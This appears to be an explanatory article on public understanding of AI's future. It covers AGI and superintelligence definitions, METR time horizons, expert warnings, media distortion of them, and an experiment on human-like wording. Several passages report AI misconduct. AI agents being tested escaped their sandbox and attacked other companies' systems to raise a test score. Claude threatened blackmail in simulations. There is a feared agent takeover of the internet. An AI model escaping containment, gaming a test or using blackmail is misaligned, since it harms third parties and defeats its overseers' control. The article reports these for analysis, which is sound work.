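# Public understanding of AI's future and human-centred descriptions of superintelligence

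## What the question is and what "human-centred" means

Public understanding of the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the field believe about how capable AI will become, whom it will help or harm, and how much it will change ordinary life. In *VET* (2026), which offers a way to sort public claims about AI, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris notes that the large majority of adults have no access to formal teaching on the subject. Much of what they learn about it comes from news coverage and social media.

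What people hear through those channels often compares AI with humans. For example, a company promises "human-level" AI, a commentator imagines a genius inside a computer, and an economist writes about a replacement worker. This raises the questions of what people think AI will do and whether describing it in human terms hides how much it could do.

The questions are connected because a poll can only record people's reactions to AI as they picture it. Someone who pictures AI as a clever colleague and says they expect "some change" may be giving a sensible answer about that kind of AI, but we would learn little from it about their view of a system that outpaces every laboratory on Earth.

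Human comparisons can also make today's AI systems look more capable than they are. Morris argues that people who assume AI has a human-like spread of skills see it do one thing well and then trust it with something it does badly. The claim that human comparisons make future systems look less capable than they could be needs its own evidence.

### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, broadly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give one of the most exact, defining it as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". They explicitly based the definition on humans because they considered humans the only existing example of general intelligence.

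Their method starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. The method divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, mathematics and speed, and gives each a weight of 10%. An evaluator then gives the AI the kind of tests that psychologists give people, and a total of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 57%, including the full 10% for mathematics and nothing for storing new long-term memories.

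A scale like this has a ceiling. Its mathematics tests run only up to calculus, so a system that settles century-old conjectures gets the same 10% as one that just passes the tests.

Others choose a different human standard. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this description and rejects it, arguing that human cognition is itself specialised, so a list of human tasks is a poor test of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered counting an AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit, but reject this standard because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

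Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. An early definition, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

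Bostrom's wording sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. It covers a system that does a great physicist's life's work in a month, and also systems so far beyond that level that the comparison would be useless. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* illustrates this range with a line that places the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side and extends far past both.

Karnofsky (2016) defines transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition appears in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Such a system might lack many human abilities. Karnofsky's examples include AI that speeds up one very important area of science but remains limited elsewhere, and AI that makes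 surveillance much easier by reducing the work of reading through large amounts of data.

People do not vanish from this definition, though. Karnofsky thought the short version left too much to judgement and added a longer one, under which AI qualifies in any of three ways:

- It could do everything that human scientists would need to do to develop a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of total wages, for about what it costs to employ people.
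- It could itself be the driving technology, as with surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Two of the three again use human workers as the yardstick. Even the short version uses human history to convey scale, although "more significant than" allows for something larger.

Defining AI by its effects is also imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what counts as radical. Another covered any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, regardless of its effects. People use "transformative" even more loosely in ordinary speech, and Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress that it meant a change of "extremely large magnitude", well beyond what people usually mean by a "transformative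 technology" or a "4th industrial revolution".

### Three senses of "human-centred"

A human-centred, or anthropocentric, framing describes AI or its effects using human beings as the reference point. The phrase covers three habits that are easy to confuse.

Some descriptions of AI use people as the measure. A news story that a program reads X-rays at "human level" compares it with human performance, while other descriptions use human working time or the cost of hiring someone. Such descriptions can be accurate, but they don't distinguish between systems above the human level. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and a program that beats the first one every time are both "superhuman".

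A description of AI can be human-centred in the sense that it uses people as the model, as when a user says that a chatbot "wants" to please or "got confused". This is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as thoughts, motives or feelings to something that is not human. It need not involve any estimate of ability. People say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees without thinking it clever. But anthropomorphism can change whom people blame. Gebru and Bender, in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, object to talk of a "rogue model" because it shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

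In one sense of "human-centred", only effects on people count. An office worker who wonders whether AI will take their job and a researcher who signs a warning about extinction are both concerned with what happens to human beings. Their question leaves out effects on animals, and on AI systems if they turn out to have interests. Karnofsky's test of importance is also limited to people, since it depends on how many of them a development affects and how deeply. The best-known warning of recent years, the 2023 statement that ranked the "risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war, did not need to specify human extinction because readers would assume it.

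The extinction example counts against any simple claim that human-centred description makes AI look small, because the warning is entirely human-centred and describes about the largest effect on people that anyone can name. A critic of human-centred language therefore has to say which habit makes AI look small. The most likely one is measuring AI against humans, since this bears directly on how capable people imagine a system to be. Counting only human interests would leave out other interests, but that is a different fault from misjudging the size of the effects on humans.

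Designers use "human-centred AI" in a different sense, for systems that serve people's needs and keep people in control. Someone can support this design ideal and still think "human-level" is a bad way to describe what a machine can do.

### The time horizon, and what AI can do in late 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the non-profit research institute METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), proposed one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizon. The measure is meant to express what AI can do "in terms of human capabilities". A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

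To get the number, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve that predicts the AI's success from the human time, and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the figure describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't carry over to all work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

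By this measure progress has been very fast. In March 2025 the best models had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Everyday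 research work is also messier than a test. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. AI in late 2026 can thus complete many well-specified software tasks that take skilled people hours, but it can do much less when the goal is vague or success is hard to check.

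### From a statement to a poll answer

A belief about AI's future often has a four-step history, and the content can change at each step. Someone makes a statement, a news outlet or social media post passes it on, a reader interprets it, and a pollster later asks that reader a question and records the answer.

Researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly posted screenshots of METR's time-horizon chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes their usual message: AI is improving so fast that it may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference on its own page, saying that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

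In *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), Coast FM shortened the message further, telling its audience that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the length of tasks AI could complete, which is not the same as its ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on the chart do not represent equal gains in ability, so "twice as good" has no clear meaning.

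Many statements start out much less precise than a measurement. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that we are "now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which machine progress runs beyond human prediction or control. Eleven days later the science site Mapping Ignorance published a rebuttal, *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). Some readers will have seen the claim only in that rebuttal, under a headline that contradicts it.

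A respondent who tells a survey that AI will destroy jobs may have seen METR's chart, a post about it or a radio station's summary of it, or may be thinking of a friend who lost work last month. The poll records the same answer in each case. When the percentage of people giving that answer rises from one year to the next, the poll alone cannot show whether AI changed, the coverage changed, or people understood the question differently.

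## What experts and companies say about AI's future, and how the media report it

People who speak publicly about AI's future may be warning of a danger, forecasting what the technology will do, or asking a government to act. News reports often don't distinguish clearly between these. In 2026, for example, they repeatedly presented requests for the means to slow AI down as demands to slow it down immediately.

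### Two collective warnings

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the company heads Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

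The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that gives no probability or date for extinction and does not say how it might happen. The organisers kept it short on purpose. According to the web page that carried it, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to publicise how many experts shared that concern. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% over a century could sign it, and so could someone who expected extinction within ten years. The list of names is therefore good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but it reveals little about how large they thought the risk was.

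The signatories also had different interests. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were warning about a technology their own companies were building, while the academics who signed had no such product. New rules could cost the companies money or protect them from smaller rivals.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from the political left and right. The signatories gave no probability of disaster, but the conditions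 reflect their uncertainty, since the ban could end if the evidence changed. It's hard to see what AI companies would gain from a ban on the most ambitious thing they are trying to build.

### Forecasts from company leaders

Company leaders tend to be bolder when they speak for themselves. Elon Musk, head of the AI company SpaceXAI, has predicted that advances in AI and robotics will make work and money irrelevant within about a decade. Morris groups this forecast with Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" and Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as part of an optimistic story that the heads of AI start-ups and their investors often tell.

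Forecasts like Musk's help companies sell AI. An investor who believes that machines will soon do all paid work has a good reason to invest in the companies that build them. The forecast is also vague enough to fit many outcomes. Work might become "irrelevant" because nobody needs a wage, or only because some people can afford to stop earning one.

Amodei attaches more conditions to his forecasts. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he repeats his belief that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", but adds that people would have to wield it carefully. In January he had published a 38-page essay about AI's dangers. In it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language that often sounded like religion or science fiction. He also criticised the optimism that followed, which he thought ignored real threats,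 and wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

### The calls to slow down in 2026

A security breach changed the tone that summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 28 July, three days after saying that we were "in the singularity", he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

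On the same day, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The employees found it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

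*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the letter's signatory list from the first day, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. By the next day the letter had 1,224. According to a tally by Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz notes that the share was much higher among the best-known names.

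Those who did sign disagreed about the urgency. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know "whether or when" a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Ball's colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, criticised the letter for playing down the danger. The letter opens with the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapse, and who begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

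Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. Rules that bind every company at once, with a way to verify compliance, remove most of that disadvantage. A worried company and its employees therefore have much less to lose by asking for such rules than by slowing down first.

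Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to contribute so much to building its successors that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by infecting its computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

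The essay contains a three-step plan:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Amodei wrote, "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

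Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced systems. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

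### Sorting the claims: the VET framework

Morris designed the VET (valence, effectiveness and trajectory) framework to compare claims as different as these. Valence is how good or bad the speaker thinks AI is. Effectiveness is how capable and reliable they think it is. Trajectory is how fast they expect things to change, and Morris divides it into three parts: technical progress, adoption by people and organisations, and impact on society. These parts can move at different speeds. For example, AI might quickly learn to find promising drugs, but the drugs would still reach patients slowly if clinical trials and regulatory approval took as long as before.

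Morris uses the three dimensions to describe four stories that dominate discussion of AI in the United States.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Morris cites "The Gentle Singularity" as one example of Hype and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as an example of Doom. For Denial, Morris cites *The AI Con*, in which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that AI systems only imitate understanding. Normalcy is the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did.

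The scheme brings out similarities that a division into optimists and pessimists would hide. Hype and Doom both assume that AI is powerful and improving fast, and differ only in whether they see this as good or bad. This is why Morris thinks that even Doom stories can lead people to trust today's AI too much. Morris also finds a tension within Denial, whose supporters often argue both that AI doesn't work and that companies will adopt it so fast that it does great harm. Both claims can be true, since an employer can replace people with a system that does their job badly.

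Morris discusses the 2023 extinction statement under the Doom narrative. Its valence is plainly negative, and an AI would have to be powerful to cause extinction. But the signatories didn't specify a trajectory. Morris concedes that some of them may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period. Someone who expected slow progress could therefore have signed, but none of the four narratives combines a slow trajectory with strong effectiveness.

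Amodei's September essay fits these categories less well. It scores high on effectiveness and fast on trajectory, so it should be either Hype or Doom, but Amodei both expects cures for most major diseases and fears the takeover of the internet. On a single scale from negative to positive, enormous expected benefits and harms would average out near the middle, where people who expect little to happen would also score. Amodei also thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, but a valence score records whether a speaker is for or against AI, not what would change their mind.

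Using VET to judge claims as well as sort them raises a further problem. Morris says that each narrative exaggerates something, and describes the disasters in Doom stories as extremely improbable. Many AI researchers disagree. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They may be wrong, but classifying a claim as "Doom" doesn't show that it is exaggerated.

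### From text to headline

The wording of the 2023 statement began to change before any journalist had reported it, when the Center for AI Safety's own press release described the risk in its headline as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war. Someone could believe that even if they thought AI posed a much smaller risk than nuclear war, for instance because hardly anyone is working to reduce the AI risk.

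News outlets then changed the warning in other ways. Roose's New York Times report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), began by saying that AI "might one day pose an existential threat to humanity", but the headline leaves out "might" and "one day". A New York news site ran the Associated Press story as *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023). A local paper, the Alva Review-Courier, printed nearly the same text under a milder headline, *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023). For ABC News, Zahn (2023) wrote of "the threat of mass extinction" in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*.

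Headline writers also differed over whom to credit with the warning, though all were describing the same list of more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's press office credited "Top AI Scientists", while the New York Times credited industry leaders. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) names only executives in its headline, although its first sentence puts researchers first. IT Brew (2023) compared the list to "a who's who of corporate leaders", though it also mentioned Hinton and Bengio and noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, had not signed. A reader who saw only the headline about executives would have had more reason to suspect a commercial motive than one who saw the headline about scientists.

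Morris argues that coverage of the statement made extinction seem near and cites Roose's article as an example. The article doesn't support this very well. Its headline has no date, and its opening sentence places the danger at some unknown time in the future. The article more clearly changes the statement by turning a recommendation about priorities into a claim about what AI does.

Later statements had more conditions that news reports could leave out. The October 2025 signatories wanted a prohibition that would last until two conditions were met. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) called this a "halt" in the headline and a "pause" in the text. "Pause" suggests something temporary, but a ban that depends on scientific consensus might never end. The headline also called the signatories "tech leaders", though they included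 many other public figures.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI that can improve itself. The company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's headline was *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Neither headline mentions an option, but both have some basis, because Anthropic also said that a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing".

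Two outlets reported the July letter very differently. SiliconANGLE's headline, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), states the request accurately. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opens by saying that staff had urged the US government to slow AI development, and only its second sentence correctly describes the letter as a request for tools. Anyone who stopped after the first sentence would have thought that more than 1,000 AI workers wanted a slowdown now. Some of them did, as Gao's comment shows, but the letter's careful wording had allowed people who did not want one to sign too.

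Media reports can also reduce a range to its most alarming number. Amodei worried about a takeover of the internet in 6 to 12 months. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that it "could be as soon as six months from now". This is accurate, since six months is the lower end, but readers don't learn that there was a range.

The clearest case of a headline reversing an expert's position involved Amodei's November essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column, discussed the essay under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", although Amodei had written that stopping was undesirable. Further down, the column accurately lists the proposals, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

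These cases show that coverage can change a statement, but only a count across a large sample could show how often it does. There is reason to expect the changes to make statements more extreme and negative. Morris cites research which found that traditional and social media tend to amplify such messages, and suggests that this is why the Normalcy view gets less attention than the other three. A headline saying that experts want better tools for a possible future slowdown may get less attention than one saying that they are begging someone to stop them. Researchers have run experiments to test whether such headlines change what readers believe.

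### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many people suspect that AI companies' warnings about AI are a sales pitch. Alexander, who disagrees, lists the main forms of this suspicion. One is that companies stress the danger to make their products seem powerful, since a system capable of killing everyone would also be capable of office work. Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that companies are seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they hurt its competitors instead.

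Trent (2026) argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic uses "existential risk" as marketing. Quartz wrote more mildly that Amodei's January essay, which described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", also read as "a positioning statement". According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, people can readily dismiss claims about powerful AI as a Silicon Valley "marketing ploy". The study suggests that this works especially well after scandals such as Theranos, the blood-testing company that exaggerated what its technology could do.

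The argument about regulatory capture is more precise about who would pay. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, said the audits and evaluators in Amodei's November plan are fixed costs. He argued that a large company with a single family of models can absorb them, but that they would crush the many small firms that adapt models for particular businesses. VandeHei and Allen report both this objection and safety advocates' reply that small models carry risks of their own, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

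Karpf (2026) has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that the proposals in the September essay all benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. "He is not worried enough to delay going public", Karpf writes. The proposals would require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks only because the government puts them there.

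A later event supports Karpf's point about who benefits. In October, a draft AI bill written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz made this criticism despite sharing Anthropic's fears about AI.

The first of Alexander's three replies to the cynics is that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the survey were academics with no company affiliation, and 72% of them wanted more priority for safety research. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, at the risk of losing $2 million in shares. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so having a commercial interest doesn't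 always make people more alarmed. This evidence shows that serious concern is common outside the companies, but it doesn't quite show that outsiders are equally concerned, because Alexander gives no matching survey of company staff.

The second reply is that Amodei discussed these risks years before he had anything to sell, so he is unlikely to have invented them as marketing. He discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a written debate in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke of the danger of an arms race and hoped that AI organisations could cooperate. This is a better reply to Trent than to Karpf, because someone can hold a sincere belief for over a decade and still prefer rules that suit their company.

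Alexander also thinks the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid. Companies that describe their product as a threat to humanity invite politicians to restrict it, as the politics of 2026 suggest. Berkowitz reports that by September Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and that members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with the "threat". The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to pace development together, in a letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September.

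The companies may also have been acting in their own interest. If politicians were already preparing to act, supporting regulation gave the companies a chance to help write the rules. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. By the end of November, the warnings had also led to few legal constraints on the companies. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to regulate. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

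Karpf and Sacks also want opposite things. In September Karpf complained that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself. In November Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", which partly answers that complaint. Sacks called this legal mandate regulatory capture. No proposal could satisfy both critics, so we can learn little about a plan from the accusation that it is self-interested. It's more useful to ask who each rule would burden. A company with a reason to exaggerate may still make an accurate forecast, so the views of people with no commercial interest in AI are especially important here.

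In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, everyone would know that the essay was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing, but by the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, pushed back its schedule for releasing advanced models, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is a real setback for a company in a race, but far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes the whole industry can gain.

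## Whether reading about AI changes people's views

The Hugging Face incident, Altman's remark about pacing AI and the employees' open letter all came within about a week in July 2026. If polls had found more Americans worried about AI in August than in June, the cause could have been any of the three or something else, such as layoffs at a large employer. Asking respondents what they had read would only partly help identify the cause, because people already worried about AI may read more about its dangers.

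Random assignment deals with this problem. A researcher lets chance decide who reads which text, so that with enough people the groups are alike on average in age, politics, earlier worries and even traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the text is the likely cause. Often one group, the control group, reads nothing or something neutral. Researchers use it to measure how much answers change without the text, for instance because people think harder the second time.

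Experiments take place in an artificial setting. Participants are paid to read pages that they might have scrolled past at home, and they answer questions minutes later. An experiment can therefore show how a text affects its readers, but not how much a summer of news coverage changed a country's views.

### Testing human-like wording

Critics of anthropomorphic language say it leads readers to overrate AI, blame the wrong party or fear the wrong things. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested these claims on 815 people in the United States. Between January and May 2026, they recruited people with no training in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant answered questions about AI, read one of five randomly assigned packets containing seven or eight pages of articles,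 and then answered more questions. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

Four of the packets had a neutral tone. Two explained large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two explained recommendation systems, which choose the products and videos that websites show people. Each technology had one packet with human-like wording and one without. In the human-like version, the researchers wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which became "the mechanisms behind them" in the other version. They also replaced verbs that suggest human activity with plainer ones, such as "crafting" with "producing", and rewrote sentences so that AI was a tool that someone used instead of the one acting.

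The fifth packet, called Doomsday, warned of AI's dangers. It combined excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article on Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. The researchers included it to check that reading in one sitting could change people's answers at all. Without it, a finding that wording made no difference could have meant only that half an hour of reading doesn't change answers, whatever the text says.

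To isolate the wording, Hou and colleagues subtracted one change from another:

effect of wording = (after − before, human-like text) − (after − before, plain text)

For example, readers of the human-like text on language models and readers of the plain version both became 0.13 points more positive about AI's effect on society, on a five-point scale. The estimated effect of the wording was therefore zero.

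### What a Bayes factor measures

An estimate of zero from a few hundred people doesn't prove that the true effect is zero. The p-value, the usual test in psychology, is little help here, because a high one can mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect it. Hou and colleagues therefore relied on the Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another:

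Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A factor of 10 means the results were ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. A factor of 0.1 means the opposite, and researchers usually invert it and report it as 10 in favour of no effect. By the convention Hou and colleagues followed, a factor between one third and 3 is inconclusive, above 3 is moderate evidence, and above 10 is strong evidence.

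To work out how likely a hypothesis is, a reader has to multiply the Bayes factor by the odds they would have given the hypothesis beforehand. When the researchers combined the two technologies, they found a Bayes factor of 8.21 in favour of wording having no effect on views of AI's social impact. A reader who had thought both hypotheses equally likely would end up about 89% sure that there was no effect, while one who had started at 10 to 1 in favour of an effect would still think an effect slightly more likely than not.

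Calculating how well "there is an effect" fits the data also requires an assumption about how large the effect might be. Hou and colleagues assumed that effects, if real, would cluster around zero with a typical size of one eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point question. A hypothesis that allows for large effects fits badly when the data show a tiny one, so assuming a wider range makes "no effect" fit better by comparison. When the researchers halved the range, most conclusions held, but several results that had counted as moderate evidence for no effect became inconclusive. The experiment is therefore better evidence against effects of half a point than against effects of a tenth of a point.

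### What the danger text changed

The danger text had by far the clearest effects. The table shows the average change in each view, with the four neutral packets for comparison. The first three rows use five-point scales, and the last uses a scale from 0 to 1.

| View | Danger text | Neutral texts | Bayes factor for the danger text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 | 147,324 for a change |
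| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 | 36.87 for a change |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 | 1.47 for no change |
| AI will replace human work | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 | 7.01 for no change |

The result on losing control is strange. Much of the packet was about AI that seeks power or resists its owners, but the Bayes factor was inconclusive and the average fell slightly.

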